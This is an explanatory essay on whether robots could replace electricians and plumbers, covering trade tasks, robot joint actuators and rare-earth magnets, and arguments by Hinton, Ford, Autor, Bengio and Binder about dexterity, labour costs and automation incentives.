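# Whether robots threaten electricians and plumbers: manual dexterity, labour costs and the supply of rare-earth magnets

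## What electricians and plumbers do, and what a robot would need to do it

Electricians install, maintain and repair the wiring that carries power, light and data through a building. Plumbers do the same for the pipes that carry water, gas and waste. People learn both skilled trades through an apprenticeship, which takes four or five years and includes about 2,000 hours of paid work each year. The United States had 818,700 electricians' jobs in 2024, about two thirds of them with electrical contractors, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians*. Most US states license electricians, and most also license plumbers, according to the Bureau's *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters*.

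Many people now advise the young to become electricians or plumbers because they expect artificial intelligence (AI) to take over office work first. One argument for this advice is that robots face two barriers: they lack skilled hands, and the motors in their joints need magnets made from rare earths, a group of metals in scarce supply. The counterargument is that high wages in the trades and heavy investment in robots will gradually remove both barriers. Which argument is stronger depends partly on what the work involves and how a robot moves.

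### Replacing a consumer unit

A consumer unit, which Americans call an electrical panel, is the box where the supply to a home splits into separate circuits, each with its own fuse or circuit-breaker. Most of the work in replacing one is checking the condition of the rest of the wiring.

Electricians have to travel to the job, and driving was a requirement for 58% of US electricians in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements Survey*. Electrical Safety First's *Replacing a Consumer Unit in Residential and Similar Premises* (2025) gives British electricians guidance on the work itself. Before replacing the old unit, the electrician asks the occupant about known faults, opens the box to see what kind of wiring the house has, and takes measurements. One of these is the earth fault loop impedance, roughly the resistance along the path that current would take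 if a live wire touched earthed metal. If it is too high, a fuse may not blow in time. Other tests check that each circuit's protective (earth) conductor is unbroken and that the insulation still holds. According to NICEIC's *Replacing a consumer unit in a dwelling* (2021), these checks are done beforehand because a defect found after the swap may prevent the electrician from switching a circuit back on, which often leads to a quarrel with the client.

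The findings can change or stop the job. Electrical Safety First tells the installer not to proceed if the main earthing is inadequate and the customer refuses an upgrade. Lighting circuits in homes built before 1966 may have no protective conductor. Old rubber-insulated cable is worse because its insulation is likely to deteriorate as the electrician handles it, so the charity strongly recommends replacing the cable before the unit.

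The electrician then has to get the power turned off, which means arranging for the network operator to have the main fuse out unless the home has a suitable isolating switch ahead of the unit. The electrician removes the old box, mounts the new one and reconnects every cable. *Consumer Unit Replacement*, from the training firm Elec Training, says this swap may take a few hours, and the testing and extra work considerably longer. The electrician repeats the earlier tests and checks each residual current device, a switch that cuts the power when current leaks to earth, once with an instrument and once with its own test button. Before the insulation test, the electrician has to join the line and neutral conductors together so that the test voltage does not damage electronics on the circuit. The job ends with a signed certificate. In England and Wales, an installer outside the registered self-certification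 schemes must normally notify the building control body before starting.

### Finding and repairing a leak behind a wall

The usual signs of a hidden leak are a stain, peeling paint, a musty smell or an unexpectedly high water bill. *How do you find a water leak inside a wall?*, from WaterSafe, a British register of plumbers, describes a simple check, which is to turn off everything that uses water, read the meter, and read it again a few hours later. A higher second reading means that water is escaping but doesn't show where. *How to Detect and Repair Hidden Plumbing Leaks*, from the contractor AJ Danboise, explains that plumbers find the place by listening with sensitive microphones, looking for temperature differences with an infrared camera, or filling the drained pipe with a tracer gas that escapes through the hole.

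Getting to the pipe is often harder than locating the leak. Wagner Mechanical, another contractor, says in *Why do I need leak detection?* that access is by far the biggest variable in the job. A pipe behind an uninsulated interior wall is fairly easy to reach, but one behind kitchen cabinets or under a concrete slab is much harder. The plumber shuts off the water and cuts an opening, taking care not to hit electrical wiring or weaken the structure.

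Pipes seldom come in the exact length needed, so the plumber measures, cuts and bends a new piece to fit. Plumbers solder copper pipes and often screw steel ones together, according to *What Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters Do*, a US government text from 2012. In WHYY's *Why trade jobs like plumbing are safe from A.I*, the computer scientist Nikhil Krishnaswamy pointed out that "right to tighten" depends on where the body is relative to the pipe, so a plumber in an awkward position may have to make what feels like a turn to the left. Afterwards the plumber refills the pipe and watches a pressure gauge. Someone else may have to repair the wall.

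The two jobs have little in common technically, but they break down into much the same steps.

| Step | Consumer unit | Leak behind a wall | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Bring tools and the new unit to the home | Bring tools, sometimes in an emergency | Mobility |
| Diagnosis | Question the occupant, inspect and measure circuits | Read the meter, listen, scan the wall | Thought, with hands for the instruments |
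| Access | Reach the box and the sockets; get the supply cut off | Shut off the water, move cabinets, open the wall | Mobility and hands |
| Work in a tight space | Take out the old unit and feed stiff cables into the new one | Cut out the damaged pipe and fit a new length | Hands, and a body that can hold the posture |
| Joining | Fix each wire in its terminal | Solder, screw or clamp the pipe | Hands |
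| Testing | Test every circuit and protective device | Refill and watch the pressure | Thought and hands |
| Sign-off | Certify and, where necessary, notify | Record the work, explain it, send the bill | Thought, and sometimes legal standing |

Almost everything in the table involves using the hands, and electricians and plumbers report the same. In O*NET's *Electricians*, part of a US database of occupations, 96% of respondents said they use their hands to handle, control or feel objects continually or almost continually. The figure in O*NET's *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters* is 86%. About two thirds of those plumbers also work in cramped, awkward positions at least once a week.

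Thinking is the only part of the work that a machine could do without a robot body. A phone app can suggest why a circuit keeps tripping, but a person has to hold the probes and do the repair. To do the whole job alone, a machine would need reasoning, mobility and manual dexterity, each good enough to cope when a wall contains something unexpected.

### New construction, renovation and repair

How often workers run into something unexpected depends on the kind of work. In new construction, the walls are still open and drawings show where everything should go. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that installing a system in a new building is often less complicated than maintaining one in an existing building, because the wiring is easier to reach. New buildings also repeat layouts, such as the same bathroom on twenty floors, and contractors can have some assemblies made in a workshop. The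 difficulty for a robot is that the site changes from day to day as other crews move through it with their materials.

Renovation work combines old and new parts. A new consumer unit, for example, is a standard product with instructions, but the cables that enter it may be sixty years old, and whoever last altered them may have left no record. A robot whose training data covered the new unit could still encounter a cable colour or junction it had never seen.

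Repair is the least orderly of the three. The walls are closed, people live in the house, and the worker still has to find out what is wrong. Plumbers are also often on call for emergencies, including on evenings and weekends, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Engineers call such a place an unstructured site, meaning that it differs each time and nobody has arranged it for machines. In a warehouse, by contrast, the owner can map the shelves and keep them in place. Krishnaswamy told WHYY that people could in principle rebuild their buildings so that robots could navigate them, but only at enormous cost.

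### How a robot joint moves

A robot arm is a chain of rigid links, and an actuator drives each joint between them. The actuator usually contains a motor, a reducer, a sensor and control electronics. To raise a forearm, the controller calculates how far or how hard the joint should turn and sends current through copper coils in the fixed part of the motor. The coils produce a magnetic field, which pushes on permanent magnets attached to the rotor, the part that spins. The rotor turns fast but with little force, so the reducer, a precision gearbox, makes the motion slower and stronger. A sensor called an encoder measures the angle, and the controller compares it with the target and corrects the current many times a second.

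Each joint of *AGILOped*, an open-source humanoid (a robot of roughly human shape), uses a bought-in actuator that costs $545. *AGILOped* (2025) reports that the motor turns 36 times for each turn of the joint. The joint's peak torque, or turning force, is 40 newton-metres, enough to hold up about four kilograms at the end of a weightless one-metre arm. Its rated torque, which it can sustain, is only 18 newton-metres, enough to hold up just under two kilograms on the same arm. A robot that has to hold a water heater against a wall while it looks for a bracket cannot rely on the peak torque.

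Friction aside, gearing multiplies a motor's torque by the gear ratio and divides its speed by the same number. *X2-N* (2026) describes a humanoid with wheeled legs, and two of its actuators follow this rule closely. One has a gear ratio of 36, a peak torque of 20 newton-metres and a top speed of 130 turns a minute. The other has a ratio of 72, a peak torque of 40 newton-metres and a top speed of 65 turns a minute, and weighs only 50 grams more.

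A high gear ratio gives a small motor more strength for lifting, but it also makes the joint respond more slowly to force. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (Sunbeam, 2025) explains that the motor's inertia, as felt at the joint, grows with the square of the gear ratio, and that friction also rises. Doubling the ratio therefore makes the rotor feel four times as heavy to anything that pushes back on the arm. The slower response is a drawback when the robot has to start a thread without crossing it or feel whether a wire has seated in its terminal.

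Many robots use harmonic drives, which are compact gearboxes with high ratios and no play between the teeth. But these lose a lot of energy and so need a separate torque sensor at the output, as *Comparison between External and Internal Single Stage Planetary gearbox actuators* (2025) points out. Other robots use quasi-direct drives, which pair a stronger motor with less gearing, so that the controller can estimate force from the motor current alone. (*Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025) reserves the term for ratios below 10 to 1, but *X2-N* applies it to all four of its actuators, whose ratios go up to 72 to 1.) With less gearing, the motor and its magnets must supply more of the torque.

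Hands are harder still, because they need many joints in very little space. Of the 110 separate joint movements in Sunbeam's inventory of the human body, 68 are in the fingers and toes. Electric motors also produce little power for their weight, about 100 watts per kilogram compared with roughly 500 for muscle, according to *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (2025). Hydraulic actuators produce much more power per kilogram than muscle, but they tend to be bulky or hard to maintain. Some designs move the fingers with tendons, as the human body does.

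### What the rare earths do

A motor's torque comes from a magnetic field acting on a current. With half the field, a motor of the same size needs twice the current for the same torque, and its coils give off four times the heat. A larger motor can avoid the extra heat, but in an arm the added weight adds up, because the shoulder has to lift the elbow's motor and the elbow has to lift the wrist's.

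Engineers compare magnet materials by their energy product. The energy in the field outside a magnet is half the energy product times the magnet's volume (Fischbacher, Kovacs and colleagues, *Micromagnetics of rare-earth efficient permanent magnets*, 2018), so a material with a higher energy product can do the same job in less space. The best commercial neodymium-iron-boron (NdFeB) magnets exceed 438 kilojoules per cubic metre, compared with 80 for Alnico, an older alloy, and 40 for ferrite, a cheap ceramic, according to Innovate UK's *Rare Earth Permanent Magnet Manufacturing* (2025). On those figures, a ferrite magnet needs about eleven times the volume of an NdFeB one. The difference for a whole motor is much smaller, because the magnet is only one part of it. Emerson Alden (2026), a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, estimates that a ferrite motor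 is about 30% heavier for the same torque, and expects the extra bulk to matter most in small joints, especially in hands.

Two light rare earths, neodymium and praseodymium (together NdPr), make up over a quarter of most NdFeB magnets by weight. Iron is strongly magnetic, but the direction of its magnetism changes easily. In a crystal with neodymium and boron, iron keeps its magnetism along one axis, which makes the magnet both strong and hard to demagnetize.

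The coercivity of an NdFeB magnet, its resistance to losing its magnetism, drops quickly above 100 °C, as *Net Shape 3D Printed NdFeB Permanent Magnet* (2016) notes. A joint working hard draws a high current, which heats the motor. If the magnets get too hot while the coils' magnetic field opposes theirs, they can permanently lose part of their strength. Manufacturers therefore replace some of the NdPr with small amounts of two heavy rare earths, dysprosium (Dy) and terbium (Tb), which raise coercivity but make the magnet slightly weaker. According to US Department of Energy figures cited by Alden, a kilogram of magnet for use up to 120 °C contains 272 grams of NdPr and 28 grams of dysprosium, and raising the limit to 150 °C means replacing another 14 grams of NdPr with dysprosium. Two fifths as much terbium has the same effect, at a much higher price.

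Manufacturers can also use less dysprosium and terbium. In grain boundary diffusion, they coat a finished magnet with one of these metals and heat it, so that the metal spreads along the boundaries between the crystal grains, where it is most effective. Innovate UK reports that this raises coercivity (resistance to demagnetisation) without the usual loss of magnetic strength, and Alden says it often cuts the dysprosium needed by half or more. A humanoid contains a few kilograms of magnets, so the heavy rare earths in it weigh only grams.

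### Three meanings of "threat"

People who ask whether robots threaten electricians can mean quite different things, and the answer may be yes to one and no to another.

Replacement means that a machine, instead of an electrician, goes to the house, completes every step in the table and leaves a safe circuit. A robot that a distant worker controls (teleoperation) would count too, since the local electrician still loses the job. Somebody would also have to sign the certificate. Replacement needs both capable hands and a large number of robots, so both barriers apply to it in full.

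Saving labour requires much less of a machine than replacing a worker does. If a workshop delivers a bathroom's pipes already joined, or a robot drills the holes in a ceiling, people still do the rest of the job, but each building takes fewer hours of their work. Plumbers in the late 1800s had to make their own pipe, which they no longer do, according to *Are Trade Jobs Safe From AI?* by Explore the Trades, an organisation that promotes trade careers. Whether saving labour reduces the number of jobs depends on how much more building and repair work customers order when prices fall. Most labour-saving tools don't need a humanlike hand, and some, such as software that plans cable routes, don't need a motor.

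AI can push down electricians' and plumbers' wages even without robots. If it takes over office work, some of the people who lose their jobs will retrain as electricians and plumbers, and others will steer their children into those trades. More workers would then compete for the same jobs, while households with less income would put off projects such as a new bathroom. A shortage of magnets and robots' poor dexterity would not prevent this competition, though apprenticeships and licences would delay it by some years.

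## The case that skilled trades are protected

Most prominent people who make this case expect AI to become very powerful. They recommend the trades because they think machines will take longer to match human dexterity than human intelligence.

### Hinton, Ford and Autor on physical skill

The best-known person to make this case is Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. At a conference in 2023, Hinton said that jobs "where you have to be very adaptable and physically skilled" would survive AI for a long time, according to Web Summit's *Godfather of AI on surviving the AI revolution*. He gave plumbing as his example, because manual dexterity is hard for a machine to replicate.

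Hinton gave the same advice in June 2025 on Steven Bartlett's podcast, *The Diary of a CEO*. He said it would be a long time before AI is as good as people at physical manipulation, "and so a good bet would be to be a plumber" (transcript, The Singju Post). He expected paralegals to lose their jobs much sooner. His niece, who answers complaints to a health service, used to spend 25 minutes on each letter. She now spends five, because a chatbot writes the reply and she checks it, so the service needs far fewer people like her. A chatbot can't save a plumber as much time, because most of a plumber's work is physical.

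Hinton did not say how long "a long time" was, but he guessed that AI would surpass people at almost everything within 10 to 20 years, while allowing that it might take 50. When Bartlett asked what would then be left for people to do, Hinton answered that nothing would. The transcript attributes the words straight after the plumbing advice, "Until the humanoid robots show up", to Bartlett, but they may be Hinton's, because it mixes up the two speakers elsewhere. *The scientist that helped create AI* (Royle, 2025) reports that Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, has replied to Hinton's advice that the protection is "only a temporary thing".

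In FUTURES Podcast's *Artificial Intelligence Will Transform Everything w/ Martin Ford*, an interview about his 2021 book *Rule of the Robots*, Ford, who has written several books about automation and jobs, said that a job's safety from automation depends most on how predictable its surroundings are. Robots spread quickly in Amazon's warehouses because the company can control what happens there. Driverless cars, which some people in 2009 expected within a few years, were still not generally available in 2021 because nobody can control a public road. Repetitive office work is as exposed as repetitive warehouse work, but electricians and plumbers are much safer because they solve problems in unpredictable places and need mobility and dexterity. Ford said that a robot able to do an electrician's job would require "science-fiction technology".

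Ford also pointed out that robot arms and sensors have no equivalent of Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He expected mass production to lower their prices, but not as fast as the price of computing has fallen.

Ford used the driverless car as an example and thought a taxi without a driver was probably still far off, but Waymo now runs them in several American cities. Unpredictable surroundings evidently delay automation without preventing it permanently. However, Waymo could map the streets in advance, an advantage a robot plumber would lack because no company has a map of the pipes behind people's kitchen walls.

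David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, puts more weight on judgement. In The Guardian's *The Jobs AI Can't Do* (2026), he describes human expertise as the use of learned skill to solve problems and make one-off, high-stakes decisions. He says hands-on jobs combine a lot of this expertise with dexterity and the ability to adapt to constantly changing surroundings, which is very hard for robotics. The article's main example is a diesel mechanic, but the description also fits an electrician well. An electrician who finds poor earthing, for example, has to decide whether to go ahead with a new consumer unit in that particular house, and a mistake could kill someone.

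Electricians' judgement protects them because they often have to use their hands to learn enough to describe the problem. Judgement alone would not protect anyone for long, since AI is already good at reasoning from a description. But software can only reason from sensor data or what somebody tells it. Cale Mouser, the mechanic in the article, had recently diagnosed a faulty transmission when the computer showed nothing wrong.

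Popular versions of the argument are blunter. Mike Rowe, a television host who promotes the trades, said in Axios' *Blue-collar revenge* (2025) that AI was coming for the coders and not for the plumbers or electricians. The same article cites a Microsoft ranking in which nearly all of the 40 least vulnerable occupations are manual. But the ranking covers only vulnerability to large language models, the technology behind chatbots, so it provides no evidence about whether robots will do manual work such as mending roofs.

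### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that computers could already play a good game of draughts, but nobody could build a robot that saw and moved as well as a one-year-old child. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa.

The usual explanation, which is also Moravec's, is evolution. Animals have been seeing, moving and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has given them large, efficient brain regions for this. Abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old, so people are not especially good at it and have to concentrate. The older skills look simple because they work without conscious effort, but they are hard to describe. A programmer can write rules for choosing a pipe's diameter because a plumber can explain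 how to do it. The plumber probably can't explain how fingers detect that a thread has started to cross, so the programmer can't write rules for that in the same way.

Modern AI avoids part of this problem by learning from examples instead of written rules. But language models learned from the enormous amount of text already online, and nobody has a comparable record of what hands feel as they work. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has stressed this gap.

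Moravec's paradox describes past progress in AI better than it predicts future progress. Neural networks became good at recognising objects in photographs around 2012, about ten years before chatbots could hold a good conversation. The evolutionary explanation implies the opposite order, because sight is far older than speech and should have been harder to automate. The advance in vision seems to have depended on researchers having enough computing power and labelled photographs. If somebody collects enough data on touch and movement, manipulation might improve just as suddenly. Moravec himself expected robots to rival people by about the middle of this century.

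### Demand for electricians and plumbers

In September 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Channel 4 News that the world would need hundreds of thousands of electricians, plumbers and carpenters to build the factories and data centres for AI (Fore, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will create ‘hundreds of thousands’*). He added that their number would have to keep doubling every year. He can't have meant this literally, because at that rate the 818,700 electricians' jobs in the United States would become 13 million in four years. In May 2026 he told graduates at Carnegie Mellon that "this is your time" for electricians, plumbers and other builders (Bove, 2026, *Jensen Huang’s message to electricians and plumbers*).

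Huang has a commercial interest in what he recommends. Nvidia's chips go into the data centres, and in August 2026 the company committed up to $105 billion to support one for OpenAI in Ohio. If too few young people become electricians, Nvidia will sell its chips more slowly. Nvidia also sells computers and software for robots, so it stands to gain if physical work is automated.

Demand can protect electricians by keeping them busy and well paid for as long as the building boom lasts, but it doesn't make their work any harder to automate. A shortage of electricians makes a robot electrician more valuable to whoever can build one. Bove also notes that people who build data centres have no guarantee of a permanent job afterwards.

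In the longer term, automation could increase demand for skilled trades even without data centres. Travis Kalanick, a co-founder of Uber who now has a robotics company, has asked people to imagine a world in which everything is automated except plumbing, according to the trade magazine Plumbing & Mechanical. Robots could put up a building in days, but the work would then have to wait for a plumber, who could charge a great deal. The remaining human trades would be very well paid, as long as robots couldn't do them too.

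Explore the Trades argues that workshops seldom make enough pipe or wiring assemblies to justify buying robots. This is a good argument against machines that can make only one product, but it is weaker against robots that can switch between many. The organisation also argues that homeowners may not want a machine working on their plumbing. It cites Walmart, which tried stock-checking robots in about 500 shops and gave them up, partly because staff did better and partly because many shoppers found the robots creepy. But shoppers are under no pressure to accept a robot, whereas a family with water coming through the ceiling at night may accept whatever help arrives first.

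Some promoters of the skilled trades are now more cautious. *Skilled trades leaders admit 'nothing is future-proof'* (Fore, 2026) reports that leaders at Ford and the workwear maker Carhartt still expect AI to help manual workers rather than replace them.

### The two barriers as one argument

Hinton, Ford and Autor base their case on skill. The argument about magnets comes from people who write about the robot industry and are not thinking about electricians. The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet* is typical. It responds to Nate Evans, an executive at a components supplier, who had argued that robot makers can't expand quickly because few companies make good actuators and new factories take years. It adds that every high-torque joint needs a neodymium magnet and that China has about 90% of the capacity for processing the rare earths. This slightly overstates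 the need for neodymium, since a ferrite motor can produce the same torque if the designer accepts more weight.

The combined argument seems to have no canonical author. Set out as premises, it looks like this:

1. Electricians and plumbers need dexterous hands, and much of their work is on unstructured sites.
2. Robots lack the dexterity for such work and will take a long time to acquire it.
3. Even capable robots need magnets, whose materials are scarce and mostly under one country's control, so manufacturers can't build large numbers of robots quickly.
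4. Robots can replace electricians and plumbers only if they are both capable and numerous.
5. Replacement is therefore far off.

Poor dexterity delays the first robot that is useful in these trades, while a shortage of magnets would only limit mass production. If a humanoid contains three kilograms of magnets, a laboratory can easily buy enough for one, and a thousand robots need only three tonnes. A million need 3,000 tonnes, and supply could become a problem at that scale. A lack of magnets therefore can't explain why robots don't rewire houses today. Poor dexterity also wouldn't stop a company from building a million robots for simpler jobs.

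Robots' limited dexterity and the limited supply of rare-earth magnets could each delay the replacement of electricians and plumbers, but having both barriers doesn't necessarily make the delay longer than the slower one would alone. Suppose that dexterity takes ten years to solve and magnet supply takes eight years to expand. The delay would be ten years if both efforts start now, but eighteen years if investors won't fund new magnet factories until a useful robot exists.

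### What would have to be false

The case would fail only if robots overcame both barriers much sooner than its supporters expect. "Far off" has to be judged against the length of a career. Someone who starts an apprenticeship at 18 in 2026 will turn 65 in 2073, so a barrier that lasts fifteen years would protect less than a third of that working life. Fifteen years of protection might still make the apprenticeship worthwhile, since apprentices earn wages while they learn.

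Manual dexterity would not protect electricians and plumbers if robots learned to handle unfamiliar parts in unfamiliar houses within a few years. It would also matter less if the work became easier for robots, for example because manufacturers designed pipes and cables that click together. That is much more likely in new buildings than in old ones, where the existing pipes and cables stay in the walls.

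Magnet supply would not limit the number of robots if it grew as fast as robot makers' orders, or if robot makers could manage with weaker magnets. Even if it did limit the number of robots overall, that might not protect electricians. Replacing every American electrician with one robot each would take about 2,500 tonnes of magnets, at three kilograms per robot. If robots were scarce, they would go to the buyers who could pay most, and those might well include electrical contractors, whose labour is expensive.

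If robots became dexterous enough for the work but magnets remained scarce, most electricians would carry on as before, because the few robots available would take only some of the most expensive jobs. A larger supply of magnets alone would make robots plentiful, but they still couldn't replace a consumer unit.

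## The case that the protection will not last

People who doubt that the trades are safe mostly accept that robots are clumsy today. They expect high pay for manual work to attract investment in making robots more dexterous, and better AI to make that easier.

### The incentive to build a robot

A robot that replaces a worker is worth, at most, roughly what the buyer would otherwise pay that worker. At $30 an hour, the work of all American electricians costs about $49 billion a year. If their pay doubled while the cost of motors and computing stayed the same, a company with a working robot electrician could charge up to twice as much for it, and investors could justify spending far more to develop one.

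AI could make manual work much more expensive relative to everything else. According to Epoch AI's *consequences of automating remote work*, people could do about 34% of the tasks in American jobs from home with a computer. The research group calculates that if AI took over all of those tasks, US output would double in a pessimistic scenario and grow more than tenfold in an optimistic one. In *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*, the careers writer Benjamin Todd (2025) infers that pay for the remaining physical tasks would probably also rise two- to tenfold.

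The upper end of that range does not follow from Epoch AI's model. The two scenarios differ in the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily remote work can replace physical work. Pay for physical work rises in proportion to (Y/N)^(1/σ), where Y is output and N is the number of physical workers. In the pessimistic scenario, σ is 0.5 and pay slightly more than doubles, even though half of the displaced office workers move into physical jobs. In the optimistic scenario, σ is 10 and a tenfold rise in output raises physical workers' pay by only about a quarter, because cheap remote work can replace so much of what they do. Manual work becomes more expensive relative to thinking in both scenarios, so the incentive remains, but it could be far weaker than Todd's figures suggest.

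The economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that expensive labour encourages invention. He wrote that a change in relative prices is "itself a spur to invention", directed at saving whatever has become expensive. Acemoglu (2009), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, finds that scarce labour encourages technological progress if better technology reduces what one more worker would add to output, and discourages it if better technology increases that amount.

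A robot electrician meets the first condition, since a contractor with plenty of robots gains little by hiring another person. A better cable tester probably doesn't, because every electrician needs one and a shortage of electricians means fewer customers for it. High pay in the trades should therefore attract more investment in machines that replace electricians than in tools that help them. But that investment only pays for more attempts and doesn't make the machines any easier to build.

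### Data from robots already at work

Yoshua Bengio thinks the trades' protection is temporary, partly because putting more robots to work produces more data for training them. Working robots record how objects behave when pushed, gripped or dropped. Engineers use the recordings to train better robots, which more customers buy.

Selling robots for useful work is one way to address the shortage of data on touch and movement. Simulators are still too unrealistic to supply such data cheaply, as Todd points out, so developers have to build large numbers of real robots and have them move around, which is expensive. Customers who buy the robots bear much of that cost. AI may also improve the simulators, since that work is largely programming and physics.

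Bengio's argument requires robots to be useful somewhere first, though it doesn't require AI to reach human level. The data the robots collect will come from those first uses. A million robots moving boxes would teach their makers very little about corroded pipe joints, although some skills would carry over, such as adjusting a grip when something slips. For the rest, developers would need recordings of work inside people's walls, perhaps from plumbers wearing cameras and sensor gloves, or from robots that plumbers control remotely.

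### From remote work to robots

Damon Binder (2026) goes further in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people can do remotely, could soon do physical work too. Binder is a senior researcher at Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker. The article condenses a series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, that he posted on the forum LessWrong as djbinder. In Part 5, from July 2026, he asks whether an economy with AGI would know what robots to build.

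He first argues that remote work is harder than it sounds. Designing machines or animating films takes spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects will move, and some remote jobs require control in real time. An AI with all those abilities could learn to operate a robot much as a person learns to operate an excavator, passably within hours and skilfully within months. Tradespeople also know things they can't put into words, but so do office workers, so AGI would have to pick up that kind of knowledge anyway. Once one robot had learned it, it could be copied to the others, whereas each apprentice electrician has to build up four years of experience.

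He then argues that adequate robot bodies already exist. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so a machine under skilled control can do skilled work. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch, so a robot may not need a human hand to weld either.

The step from remote work to robots depends heavily on the definition of AGI. Steering a robot from another city is remote work. If AGI has to be able to do that, the conclusion is almost true by definition, but AGI will arrive later than an AI that can do only office work. If AGI only has to do office work, it may arrive sooner, but whether it could control a robot hand is an open question. The comparison with a new excavator driver is also generous, because the driver has already spent twenty years moving a body and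 handling things. Binder replies that most hand skills consist of very short actions, such as a grasp lasting a second or two, so a fleet of robot arms could practise them an enormous number of times.

### How much of the work needs hands

Binder estimates how much work would need a robot body by imagining an economy that exists to build more of itself. He starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and replaces human labour with chips and robots. The resulting economy is mostly construction, machinery, electrical equipment and other heavy industry, without consumer goods or most services. He then uses O*NET to divide the remaining occupations into tasks, and weights each task by the number of people who do it.

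| Share of the work | What people do now | What would replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Over half | Routine records, paperwork and coordination, and tasks that automation makes unnecessary | Software, or nothing |
| 6% | Drive vehicles or operate machines such as cranes | Sensors on the machine, with AI at the controls |
| 8% | Read instruments, measure parts, inspect | Fixed sensors, or a small mobile robot carrying them |
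| 33% | Move around and use their hands | Robots |

Epoch AI's figure of 34% for remote tasks is much lower than Binder's "over half", but it covers the whole American economy, and Binder's figure includes tasks that nobody would need to do at all. Neither figure is much use for judging a particular trade. Epoch AI found that the top five tasks are all remote in only about 13% of occupations, and an electrician's main tasks plainly aren't.

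Half of the manual work in Binder's economy is done in factories. Industrial arms are already stronger and more precise than human arms, and a factory owner can often bring the work to a machine that doesn't need fine touch. For example, a plumber has to feel a crossed thread, but an automatic screwdriving station detects one from the torque.

Another 32% is field work, done outdoors in places nobody can fully control. Binder expects it to be harder than factory work, but much of it is moving large, heavy things, which machines do well.

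The last 18% of the manual work, or about 6% of all the work, is maintenance and repair, often with some installation. This includes most of what electricians and plumbers do. Binder considers it particularly difficult to automate because breakdowns are irregular and workers have to work around whatever is already there. AGI could diagnose the fault, but a robot would still have to reach it and repair it.

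He thinks roughly humanlike robots could do most of these repairs. Current humanoids can load a dishwasher and fold laundry under remote control, though slowly and clumsily. He has seen none do anything forceful, but he attributes this to makers designing them to be safe in homes, and notes that some industrial arms lift 2,300 kilograms. That comparison is weak for plumbing because those arms are bolted to a factory floor, whereas a robot under a sink needs its strength in a small, light body, where heat limits how long the motors can push.

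### The tasks that Binder expects to resist

Binder doubts that robots could soon do every manual task. He is least sure that they could handle materials that bend, apply steady force in an awkward place, or work by feel.

Cable is a good example of a material that bends. Factories still assemble most wire harnesses (the bundles of cable inside cars and machines) by hand. Machines can cut, strip and join the wires, but none can route a whole harness. This is partly because factories could hire cheap labour and had little incentive to automate. Electricians' labour is expensive, so the incentive to automate it is greater, but the cable they install is also stiffer and may have to go through a wall.

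Binder thinks force is an easier problem to solve. A person braced against something solid can push about three times as hard as one standing free, and a robot could clamp itself to a fixed object or to a heavy weight on wheels. That would work better in a plant room than in a loft, where the nearest fixed object may be a ceiling joist.

Work done by feel, such as connecting a plug behind a panel, may take longest to automate, because today's grippers have almost no sense of touch. Binder suggests that plugging in cables in the dark could be one of the last physical tasks where people keep an advantage over robots.

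Binder guesses that if the economy had to automate everything today, a few percent of tasks could not be automated, and a larger share could be automated only awkwardly. This would hardly slow the growth he is interested in. He calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because workers from the other 19 could move to it. He expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then.

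A few percent of an economy could include an entire trade. Electricians hold only about half a percent of American jobs. Even if Binder's estimate is exactly right, most residential electricians could still have work that no robot can do.

### Old houses

Residential repair is largely missing from Binder's economy, because mending a family's bathroom doesn't help to build more robots. The owner of an automated factory can also scrap a machine that is awkward to mend and replace it with one that has fittings designed for robots. Few families would replace a house because the cable behind the bathroom tiles is hard to reach. Binder expects some manual work to remain in confined places on older equipment, at least for a while.

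In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth would slow, from supplementary work, which growth doesn't depend on. In his model, as computing expands, the economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. House repair looks supplementary, since factories could keep multiplying even if nobody fixed household taps. That might keep plumbers employed, but it wouldn't guarantee good pay, because wages in the model eventually depend on the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker.

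Binder's calculations also don't show how likely any of this is, though the likelihood and the date matter most to someone choosing a trade. A person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood".

### What follows for each kind of trade work

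If Binder is right, the electricians and pipefitters most at risk are those who fit out new factories, power plants and data centres. Their employers build similar sites repeatedly, can change the design to suit machines, and would lose the most by waiting for scarce workers. But these workers would probably do very well first. Binder expects that when AGI arrives, investors will outbid everyone else for construction workers, because people will have to build the first automated factories.

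New homes and offices come next, because a builder can order parts that suit a robot and have the robot install them before the walls are closed. The incentive to automate is weaker than in a data centre, where each week of delay costs the owner far more.

A robot and an electrician could split a single renovation job. The robot might mount a new consumer unit and connect cables that are already in place and clearly marked, while the electrician opens the walls and deals with whatever the last owner left inside them. The electrician would then spend fewer hours on each job.

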